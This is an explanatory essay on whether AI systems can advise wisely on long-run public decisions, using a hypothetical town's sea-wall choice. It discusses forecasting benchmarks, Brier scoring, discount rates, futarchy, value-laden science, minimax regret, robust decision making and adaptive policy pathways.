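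Selmer Bringsjord, who works on formal reasoning in machines, says that engineers cannot build a robot with practical wisdom, but that they can build a zombie version. He says his laboratory has videos of one. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves as though it had an inner life but has none.

Psychologists who measure wisdom face the same gap. Researchers using the Berlin model asked people what to do about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Respondents who simply forbid it score low. High scorers agree that such marriages are usually a bad idea, but they ask whether she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in a culture with different customs, and they consider how to talk to her. A language model can easily write a high-scoring answer, which shows wise performance but doesn't answer the sceptic's question about what produces it.

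Some philosophers base the sceptical case on goals instead of feelings. They argue that a wise agent must be able to deliberate about the final goal of whatever it is doing, and that an AI system can only pursue the goal it has, so it isn't wise, however well it chooses its means. The weak point is the claim about AI systems. People seldom pick a final goal from nothing. More often they start with a vague one and work out what it means. The council wants the town to do well, and might spend a year finding out whether that means keeping the houses, keeping the neighbours together or keeping the name on the map. An AI system can help by proposing readings of the goal and showing where each would lead. A sceptic can reply that proposing readings falls short of deliberating, since the system has no use for the answer.

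Sparks gives a more exact account of what would be missing. Moral judgements are odd, he points out, because people try to get them right, as with beliefs, but also act on them, as with desires. Their content is odd too. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" can't just mean "keeps a promise", since keeping a promise is sometimes wrong. People can therefore ask of any plan, however it is described, whether it would be good. He calls this ability to step back from one's own motives and question them reflective distance, and thinks that without it people would be like animals. A machine that always maximised welfare because its designers had told it to would not be making moral judgements, even if it behaved impeccably, because it couldn't question whether maximising welfare was right.

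For the same reason, Sparks is dissatisfied with a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it by watching them. Sparks objects that whole societies have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex. Once a machine had learned those preferences perfectly, it would have no uncertainty left to resolve, but Sparks would want it to assess whether satisfying them was right.

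Sparks sees no reason to think that such a machine is impossible, but he doesn't know how to build one. The problems he leaves unsolved include what would make the machine stop reflecting, and what kind of permanent uncertainty about its goals would still let it act. His essay therefore answers the claim that no machine could ever be wise, but it doesn't support the claim that any current machine is. Johnson and colleagues can be more optimistic because they require less of a machine. It could in principle use the strategies they describe whether or not anything matters to it.

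### Advisers that are not wise

The council can ask for advice without settling any of this, but it needs to know whether its decision will be better with the advice than without it. Cotton-Barratt writes that people choose more wisely when they have the advice of "deep and wise thinking", a phrase that doesn't specify who or what does the thinking.

A book of proverbs can improve a decision even though it has no experience, no stake and no concern for its readers. A council about to sign a contract late at night may do better if it remembers to "measure twice and cut once", a saying that comes from the experience of many people who cut too soon. But the same book probably also contains "he who hesitates is lost", with no guidance on which of the two applies. The council has to judge that for itself, so whatever wisdom goes into the final choice is partly its own.

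A chess engine examines the position on the board and recommends a move, usually a better one than any human player would find. It can do this without any information about why winning matters because, as Sparks observes, a good chess move is one that makes winning more likely, provided the player is trying to win. He also notes that the same move might be a blunder, a kindness to a child or part of a hustle, depending on why the player makes it. A father who consults the engine while playing his seven-year-old daughter will get moves that help him beat her, even if losing would make her cry.

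A friend who has been divorced twice and owes money to most of his family may still give good advice. When someone shows him an angry letter, he says to leave it until morning, and he is right every time. Whether he is wise depends on the definition. Tsai reports in *Wisdom* that many philosophers and psychologists think a person is wise if and only if they know how to live well. The philosopher Stephen Grimm divides this into knowing what is good for a life, knowing where one stands in relation to it, and knowing how to get there. The friend may know all of this about other people but not know where he stands himself, or he may know it about himself too and not act on it. A stricter view would also require him to live well. His advice about the letter is equally good on any of these views.

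So an adviser need not be wise, which makes the sceptical argument a much weaker objection to AI advisers. Weizenbaum accepted that computers had many good uses but wanted to ban them from choosing, and Vallor wants AI to serve human wisdom. Someone who accepts everything they say about machines could still let the council consult one, but would have a good reason not to let it sign the contracts.

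However, these examples don't cover every kind of advice. Readers of the proverbs have to do the judging themselves, and somebody else sets the engine's goal. The friend can advise on what is worth wanting, but he has lived a human life, if not a successful one, and he cares about the person holding the letter. None of the examples involves an adviser without experience or care giving good advice about what is worth wanting in a situation that nobody has faced before. The council may want that kind of advice if it asks whether the town should still be there in 80 years.

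An AI adviser could fall back on the judgements in its training data when faced with questions about ends. Sparks warns that machines trained to predict people's moral judgements risk fixing moral thought at one time and place. A model trained on the planning disputes of the last century would have learned that a town which gives up land has failed. That might be true, or it might be an assumption from a period when the land was safe to keep. To find out, an adviser would have to examine the judgements it had learned. Sparks's reflective distance, or something that serves the same purpose, would help it do so.

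Even when everyone agrees on the goal, stored advice, such as the old rule against building below the church, may not fit a new situation. Johnson and colleagues expect that better metacognition would make AI systems more robust in unfamiliar environments, easier to explain and more cooperative. If they are right, an adviser for long-run decisions needs some of the skills they list, particularly the ability to notice when a case is unlike the ones it knows, but it may not need first-hand physical experience.

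The council must also decide how much to rely on an adviser that has only part of what wisdom requires. Eisikovits and Feldman follow Aristotle in thinking that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, so people who hand their judgements to AI could lose the ability. Tsai and Ku (2024) take up this argument in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*. A critic might ask why people shouldn't simply defer to a system that is far more intelligent than they are. To satisfy both sides, Tsai and Ku propose "epistemic heed", which means using one's own reason as much as possible while heeding the system's output whenever possible. The council would have to work through the question of the two streets itself and also take the system's answer into account. This is easiest when the two answers agree. If they differ on what the town is for, the council can't defer to the system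 merely because it is more intelligent, since the callous planner was intelligent too.

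## Forecasting compared with judging what is worth doing

An AI adviser might report to the council that the sea has a one in ten chance of rising fast, and that the town ought to protect its two lowest streets. The first claim is a forecast, a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. The second is an evaluative judgement, a claim about what is worth doing or how much an outcome matters. Both may come with numbers and sound equally confident, but the town can eventually measure how fast the sea rose, not whether the streets were worth saving.

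### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score forecasts, and forecasters still use it.

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

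The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term before it is zero only if she reports what she believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating to sound bold or by moving her forecast towards 0.5 to sound careful. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

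A proper score also makes training possible. Developers give a model a question whose answer they know and the model doesn't, score the probability it produces, and adjust the model to make the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. They repeat this many thousands of times. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people anticipate what lies ahead, names this feedback as the main reason to expect forecasting systems to keep improving. Developers can also reuse old questions, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they remember the outcomes. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, start-ups give their systems snapshots of past data, change the instructions and run the same questions again.

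All this depends on having many questions. If a type of event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0.1 is right, but her expected advantage over a rival who always says 0.2 is only 0.01 per question. Luck moves the difference on any one question by much more than that. They would need about 144 independent questions before her expected lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

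The council's question about the sea will resolve only once, in 80 years. If the rise is not fast, the expert who gave a fast rise a probability of 0.1 will score 0.01, and a colleague who gave it 0.3 will score 0.09. That difference is almost no evidence about which of them understood the sea better. The scores will also come too late to train anything before the wall is built.

Evaluative judgements have a different problem, which waiting doesn't solve. To score the claim that the town should protect the two streets, somebody would need to decide the value of the outcome, o. The council could survey residents in year 80, but they may approve of the wall because they grew up behind it, and the survey won't include people who left. A panel of moral philosophers would disagree with one another. The council could turn the judgement into a forecast, for instance by asking how likely it is that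 most residents will call the wall a good decision in ten years. That forecast can be given a Brier score, but the score would measure knowledge of local opinion, which may be wrong.

### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The evidence comes mainly from two organisations, and some of it is disputed.

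The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes two types of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, while "market" questions come from sites where people bet on or predict events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report from the institute, listed GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

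They did so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in July 2026, several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the British start-up Cassi, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and settle on a final number. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Market questions often concern one-off events, so they depend less on looking up data quickly.

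A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two things are equal. Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry on the leaderboard, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the human median was still first overall that month, with 69.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing a fixed human baseline with systems that keep improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,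 some superforecasters add that if enough AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually come out ahead by chance.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a doubt about ForecastBench's market scores. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant could do well by copying it. The paper is an unreviewed forum post using data from 11 August. It found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they had seen, and no forecaster beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If that is right, the market scores partly measure how sensibly an entrant treats a crowd's opinion. There is no market on the town's sea wall, so its council would have no price to start from.

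Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems on the same new questions. It takes the median or average forecast of ten professional forecasters, does the same for the ten best bots, and calculates a head-to-head score. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

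| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still do well against the bots, though less well than before. Metaculus found that nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did by the summer.

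Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The win is weaker evidence than the table, because the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with one of the competing start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He thinks this is because much of what people call judgement in forecasting is a substitute for research they have no time to do. For example, his colleagues' system read Ethiopian election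 results in Amharic for one Cup question.

### Longer horizons and the effects of a choice

The Cup covers about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies only one encouraging result in the research on long-range forecasts, from a 25-year study in which all the forecasters were human. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has had time to test this rigorously.

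AI systems will give probabilities for long-range questions even when the forecasts may be hard to check. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system made by the start-up FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes it estimated 7 per cent and gave sensible reasons. One was that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even in 2040 it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

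Success at forecasting four months ahead may not carry over to forecasting 80 years ahead, because the two could require different methods. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus explains that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. That is good advice for forecasting next quarter's oil price, but assuming that a coast will stay as it is would be a poor starting point for an 80-year forecast. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, possibly because they start from historical frequencies in a field that keeps departing from its past patterns. Some experts he consulted see nothing wrong with the method and regard the misses as a single correlated error.

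The council also needs conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. Each cell of its table is one, such as the forecast that the cost will be 140 million if the town builds the low wall and the sea rises fast. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The company Cassi has since said that it is confident in its conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but it is describing its own product.

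Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Towns with high sea walls may suffer more flood damage than towns without them, because people build high walls where the sea is dangerous. A system that had learned this pattern could correctly forecast heavy damage for a town if it builds a high wall, and the council might conclude that walls cause floods. The council needs a causal forecast, one of what the wall itself would change. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, which a council can't do with a real town.

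### Forecasts on demand

Forethought's design for "ambient superforecasting" would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. Somebody at the town hall types in an ordinary question, such as "Will the low streets be safe?" The system then works through several steps:

1. It looks for precise questions that could stand in for the vague one and picks a few, perhaps with the user's help. One might be whether sea water will enter more than ten homes on those streets before 2040.
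2. For each precise question, a model specialised in forecasting finds reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. Here they might be streets at the same height in other towns.
3. The model searches for other relevant information, which may include the user's private data, and produces a probability or a range.
4. The system translates the results for the user and explains how the precise questions might differ from what the user wanted to know.

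The system might also warn users when a question falls in an area where its record is weak. This matters because current models, as Forethought acknowledges, are inconsistently calibrated and often can't detect when a question is unlike anything they have encountered, which is true of some of the most important questions.

Parts of the design already exist. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question a user types. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At the superforecasters' price, 50 questions would cost more than $500,000, which a small town could not afford.

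### One forecast, opposite choices

Suppose every forecaster agrees that a flood will do 100 million of damage in year 80 unless the town spends 20 million now to prevent it. The council would still have to decide how heavily to discount that damage.

PV = D / (1 + r)ᵗ

PV is the present value, D the damage, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. At 1 per cent, damage of 100 million in year 80 counts as about 45 million today, so the council should spend the 20 million. At 5 per cent, it counts as about 2 million, so the council should keep its money. The break-even discount rate is about 2 per cent.

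The choice of r isn't purely evaluative. A standard way to break it down comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey.

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, which has to be forecast. If people in year 80 will be much richer, a million will matter less to them, and η measures how quickly its value falls as consumption grows. δ discounts people's welfare merely because it comes later. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government (2006) set δ at 0.1 per cent, on the view that people should not count for less because they are born later, and reached a rate of about 1.4 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched what investments earn and used about 5.5 per cent. The same flood would count as about 33 million on Stern's figures and 1.4 million on Nordhaus's.

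A practical argument for the higher rates is that if the council put 2 million into a fund that earned 5 per cent a year, the fund would hold about 100 million by year 80 and could pay for the damage. This is a good argument if the council actually sets up the fund and none of the next twenty councils spends the money on something else.

### Machines predict, people judge

If forecasts can be scored and evaluative judgements can't, an obvious plan is to have machines forecast and people judge. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb set out the best-known version in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks, and judgement as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, and expect this to make judgement more valuable, just as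 cheaper coffee leads people to buy more sugar.

The town's table shows how this could happen. Under the council's probabilities, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, 65 million. With a perfect forecast of the sea, the council could build nothing if the rise would be slow, the low wall if it would be medium and the high wall if it would be fast. Its expected cost before hearing the forecast would be 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 110 = 41 million, so the forecast is worth 24 million.

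A better forecast could also make the council argue about what the beach is worth. The high wall destroys the beach, but suppose the low wall does not, even after the town raises it. Before the forecast, the council could choose the low wall without valuing the beach, because that wall was already 36 million cheaper. If the forecast is a fast rise, the high wall costs 110 million and the low wall 140 million, so the council has to decide whether the beach is worth more than 30 million.

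The economist Robin Hanson would build the same division into government. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013) he proposes futarchy, in which elected representatives define a measure of welfare and traders in betting markets predict which policies would raise it. For the sea wall, the council would first vote on a formula that might combine incomes, health, flooded homes and the state of the beach. Traders would then buy and sell an asset that pays out according to the town's later score on the formula. They would do so in two markets, one where trades stand only if the town builds the wall and one where they stand only if it doesn't. The organisers would cancel the trades whose condition wasn't met and return the money. The town would build the wall if the price were clearly higher in the first market.

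Futarchy also faces the problem of causal forecasts. If the council is likely to build a wall only after bad news about the coast, the price conditional on building it will reflect that news, and the wall will look harmful. Another problem is that few people want to wait 80 years for a payout. The stakes could be held in an investment fund meanwhile, but a trader would still need to care about winnings that go to her grandchildren. AI forecasters might replace the traders, since they need no payout, but without one the council would need another reason to trust their long-range forecasts.

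### Where the two activities mix

Both proposals assume that people can finish making the value judgements and then hand over a well-defined question. But somebody has to choose the question, and the choice can favour one side. If the system turns "Will the low streets be safe?" into a question about insured losses, the answer leaves out tenants without insurance. In Forethought's design, software may make that choice on its own. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says that the most advanced models already write their own questions about the future.

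A defender of the division can accept all this and have humans choose the question. Forethought suggests a tool that would look for every way a precise question fails to capture the original one, and a council could read its output before approving anything. This should work for the main question. It is less convincing for the dozens of sub-questions that a system like Cassi's generates, which nobody at the town hall will read. If the main question resolves in a few months, a bad set of sub-questions will show up in its score. A forecast for year 80 can't be scored in time to help, so somebody would have to inspect the sub-questions themselves.

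In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, an engineer in the town who declares the old foundations sound has in effect decided how much risk of collapse is acceptable.

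Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The engineer would put the chance that the foundations fail at 2 per cent, and the council would decide whether that was too high. AI forecasters seem well suited to this arrangement because they produce probabilities. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report 2 per cent, the engineer has to accept that 2 per cent is the right figure, which means deciding that she has tested enough samples and that a faulty instrument caused the odd reading from the north end.

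Values can also enter through the choice of score. Suppose the true yearly chance of a flood costing 300 million is 1 in 100, and a model puts it at 1 in 10,000. The mistake worsens the model's expected Brier score by about 0.0001, which would barely affect training, but it lowers the council's estimate of its expected loss from 3 million a year to 30,000. A score based on the logarithm of the probability penalises such mistakes much more heavily. Both scores are proper, so a perfect forecaster would give the same answer under either, but real models make errors, and the choice of score influences which ones their developers work to remove.

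The best reply to Rudner is that these choices are manageable. The engineer can publish her stopping rule before she starts testing and show how the figure changes if the odd reading was real. The council can tell developers that it cares about rare disasters. Values then still affect the forecast, but through choices that people can see and dispute. Those values don't justify reporting 2 per cent because it suits the budget.

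Inventing options is neither forecasting nor judging what is worth doing, though it draws on both. The engineer who thought of a low wall with strong foundations had to know what concrete can bear and guess that the council would pay to keep its choice open. Prediction markets can only compare policies that somebody has put forward. A defender of the division can say that invention is a third task, which people and machines can share, and that every new option is then forecast and valued in the usual way. That seems right but incomplete. An AI system could propose ten thousand sea defences in an afternoon, and whatever rule picks the five that the council sees will reflect a view of what the council wants.

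Incommensurable values, which share no common scale, threaten the idea that judgement ends in a number. Suppose the council can save the beach or the churchyard but not both, and it can't say that either is better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for whether two such options are equal. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as new steps down to the beach, would settle the matter. If the council is as torn as before, then they were not equal, and neither was better. In that case, trying harder would not let anyone fill in the payoffs that Agrawal and his colleagues ask for.

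This difficulty is within valuing, so a defender can leave the boundary where it is. A forecaster can report the expected effects on the beach, the churchyard and the tax bill separately, and the council can choose without adding them up. Futarchy can't do this, because its markets need a single measure. Hanson's supporters can answer that a vote on the weights is enough, since every public budget already trades libraries against roads. The vote would produce a decision, but once the weights are law, traders will treat them as exact, and a policy could pass because of a slight gain on a scale the council more or less made up.

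L. A. Paul describes a harder case in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include becoming a parent and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. The vampires all say they love it, but they are judging with the tastes they acquired by becoming vampires. Someone deciding whether to join them can't imagine what it is like, and doesn't know whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she would acquire. Families who must decide whether to leave the shore may be in a similar position. An AI system might accurately forecast that 80 per cent of them would be content five years after moving inland. A fisherman could believe the forecast and still be appalled by it, because he doesn't want to become someone who is content without the sea.

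The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a defender a reply. A person can give weights to the preferences of their past, present and future selves and choose the option that does best overall. Forecasters would predict what the future selves will want, and the person would set the weights. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover who one would become. On either approach, forecasting and valuing remain different activities, but the council can no longer settle its values first and then have the best option calculated from them, because each option would lead to different future values. The council also has to set weights for people other than its members' future selves, including children who will grow up inland and never think of themselves as having left the sea.

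## Choosing when no one can agree on the probabilities

Even if a council had settled how much weight to give the beach, the tax bill and the people of year 80, it would still need probabilities to calculate an expected cost. Suppose it consults three experts. One works from the town's tide record, one works from a set of climate models, and one is convinced that a distant ice sheet has started to collapse. The last three columns, one per expert, show what each option would cost on average, in millions, if that expert were right.

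| Expert | Slow, medium, fast | High wall | Low wall | No wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide record | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 100.5 | 59 | 49 |
| Climate models | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 101 | 65 | 68 |
| Ice sheet | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 107 | 119 | 236 |

All three experts did the sum correctly, but the tide-record expert's figures favour building nothing, the climate modeller's favour the low wall, and the ice-sheet expert's favour the high wall.

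### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can measure the probabilities. An insurer of thousands of houses, for example, knows roughly how many will burn down each year. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the probabilities, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed.

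The council faces a wider problem, known as deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the definition is their own. By this definition, the council is deeply uncertain even if each of the three experts is quite sure of their figures, because its members have no agreed way to choose among those figures.

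The later paper *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that uncertainty is also deep when people make decisions over time while interacting with the system they are trying to manage. If the town builds a wall and families then move in behind it, the next council faces a different problem, which the first council helped create.

The council faces deep uncertainty if it can't agree how to weigh the three columns in its table, and ignorance if the table needs a fourth column that nobody has thought of. Most long-run decisions involve both, and methods that help with the known columns may not help the council find a missing one.

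The council could average the experts' probabilities, but any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a judgement, and the result depends on which experts it happened to invite. Giving each expert a third of the weight produces expected costs of 81 million for the low wall, 103 million for the high wall and 118 million for no wall.

It is more useful to ask how far the weights would have to move before the choice changed. Leave out the climate modeller, and let w be the weight on the ice-sheet expert, with the rest on the tide-record expert. The expected costs are then:

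- High wall: 100.5 + 6.5w
- Low wall: 59 + 60w
- No wall: 49 + 187w

The low wall is cheapest for any w between about 0.08 and 0.78. The council therefore doesn't have to settle the argument about the ice sheet, provided its members agree that the ice-sheet expert's weight should fall within that range. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any long-range analysis that uses probabilities. In a case with a narrower range, people might not all choose weights that fall within it.

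### Minimising regret

Another approach uses regret instead of probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been in the same future.

Regret(*a*, *s*) = C(*a*, *s*) − min C(*b*, *s*)

As before, C(*a*, *s*) is the cost of option *a* in future *s*, and the minimum is the cost of the cheapest option *b* in that future. If the rise is slow, building nothing costs 20 million, so a town that built the high wall for 100 million has a regret of 80 million.

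| Option | Slow | Medium | Fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Low wall | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| No wall | 0 | 40 | 190 | 190 |

Under the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, a decision maker chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest, which here is the low wall. Under a more cautious rule, the town would compare the worst costs themselves (110, 140 and 300 million) and choose the high wall. That rule ignores how much the town would waste if the rise was slow. Regret includes that waste, and it also fits how people judge past councils. Lempert and colleagues describe people in the future as comparing what they inherited with what their predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight.

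A variant called relative regret divides each regret by the lowest cost in that future, on the view that wasting 30 million matters more when the job could have cost 20 million than when it would have cost at least 110 million. The maximum relative regrets are 4 for the high wall, 1.5 for the low wall and about 1.7 for no wall. The low wall still comes first, but building nothing is now a close second and the high wall is a distant last. A council that adopts the rule still has to choose which kind of regret to use.

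Minimax regret also has the well-known flaw that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose somebody proposes moving the whole town inland for 200 million, and the national government promises to refund 150 million if the sea rises fast. Moving would then cost 50 million under a fast rise and 200 million in the other two futures. Its maximum regret is 180 million, so the rule rejects it. But adding it lowers the best available cost under a fast rise from 110 to 50 million, which raises the low wall's regret in that future from 30 to 90 million. The high wall's maximum regret stays at 80 million, so the rule now picks the high wall.

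This never happens with expected cost, because each option's figure depends only on that option. It is strange that an option the council is going to turn down should settle the choice between the two walls. A defender can say that the refund changes what the town would be giving up, but that explains only why the regrets rise. A councillor who wanted the high wall could also propose the relocation scheme just to change the result.

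Lempert and colleagues mention other defects that Savage himself described. The rule can give too much importance to very unlikely disasters. In a group it can be undemocratic, because a view counts the same whether one person or fifty people hold it. Members can also shift the outcome by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues keep the idea of regret but drop the single maximum. They call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of plausible futures and on the different value systems of the people involved. Their method, robust decision making, looks for such a strategy by having people and computers take turns:

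1. The people involved sort what they know under four headings: the actions they could take now (levers), the things they can't control (exogenous uncertainties), the ways in which one thing might affect another (relationships) and the standards by which they would judge results (measures).
2. Analysts turn this into a scenario generator, a program that takes one strategy and one set of assumptions about the world and calculates what happens.
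3. The computer runs the generator hundreds to millions of times with different assumptions and works out each strategy's regret on every measure.
4. People study maps of the results and suggest a strategy that looks robust. The computer then searches for plausible futures in which it fails.
5. People alter the strategy to deal with the failures, and the computer searches again.
6. Outsiders invent surprises that break with current trends, and the analysts add these to the generator.
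7. The decision makers look at the futures in which the surviving strategy still does badly, and decide whether they can accept that gamble.

For the town, the search in step 4 might show that the low wall fails badly if the sea rises fast, the council takes fifteen years to agree to raise the wall, and the price of concrete doubles. None of these alone would ruin the plan. Knowing this, the council could start a reserve fund now and write a deadline for the vote into the plan. The improved strategy then goes back to step 4.

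A scenario generator supplies hard cases for people to test their plans against, so its job differs from that of most models, which programmers judge by how accurately they predict. A set of scenarios that is too narrow does more harm than one that includes a few impossible futures. Lempert and colleagues illustrate why with a collection of essays from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate electrically, and another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to believe, but a plan that worked in all 74 of the futures they described would have been fairly safe.

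They tried the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, using a modified version of the Wonderland simulation. Strategies that fixed a policy in advance failed in some simulated futures. The most robust strategy set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost grew too high. It did well on four different measures of what makes a future desirable. This shows that the method can produce a result, but not that the result was good policy. RAND staff stood in for the real parties, and the study makes no policy recommendations.

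A critic who prefers probabilities could object, largely correctly, that deciding which futures are "plausible" brings probabilities back in. Leaving out a rise of ten metres in 80 years, for example, amounts to giving it a probability near zero. But the method lets people start without agreeing on exact numbers. The three experts can all accept that a fast rise belongs in the set, and argue about its probability at the end if the choice depends on it.

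Robust strategies also suit some people better than others. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that an entrepreneur, or the leader of a group that feels badly wronged, may care most about the few futures with huge gains. Residents of a town whose harbour is already closing might also reasonably prefer a gamble that could save the town to a strategy that does tolerably well in every future.

### Pathways and triggers

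The strategy that did best in the RAND study changed over time, as robust strategies often do. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives a method for planning those changes in advance, worked out for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

Their central concept is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objective. Planners first set the objective, such as that the wall must withstand a flood of a certain size. They then estimate when each action will reach its tipping point in many different scenarios. This "sell-by date" can be approximate, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Next, they draw a map like that of an underground railway, with a line for each action and an interchange wherever they could switch to another. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects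 of the routes. The map also shows dead ends. If the town lets a developer build directly behind the low wall, it may have no room for the wider base that a higher wall needs.

To use such a map, planners need signposts, which are the things they monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they act. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point. Suppose the low wall is good enough until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and raising it takes 12 years from the vote to completion. At 1.5 centimetres a year, the sea would rise another 18 centimetres in that time, so the council should vote to raise the wall when the rise reaches 32 centimetres.

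| Rate of rise | Trigger, 32 cm | Tipping point, 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 0.3 cm a year | Not within 80 years | Not within 80 years |
| Medium, 0.8 cm a year | Year 40 | About year 62 |
| Fast, 1.5 cm a year | About year 21 | About year 33 |

Under a medium rise, the town finishes the work in year 52, about ten years before it needs to, because the trigger is set for the fast case. If the council delays its vote by ten years under a fast rise, the wall will be too low for about a decade.

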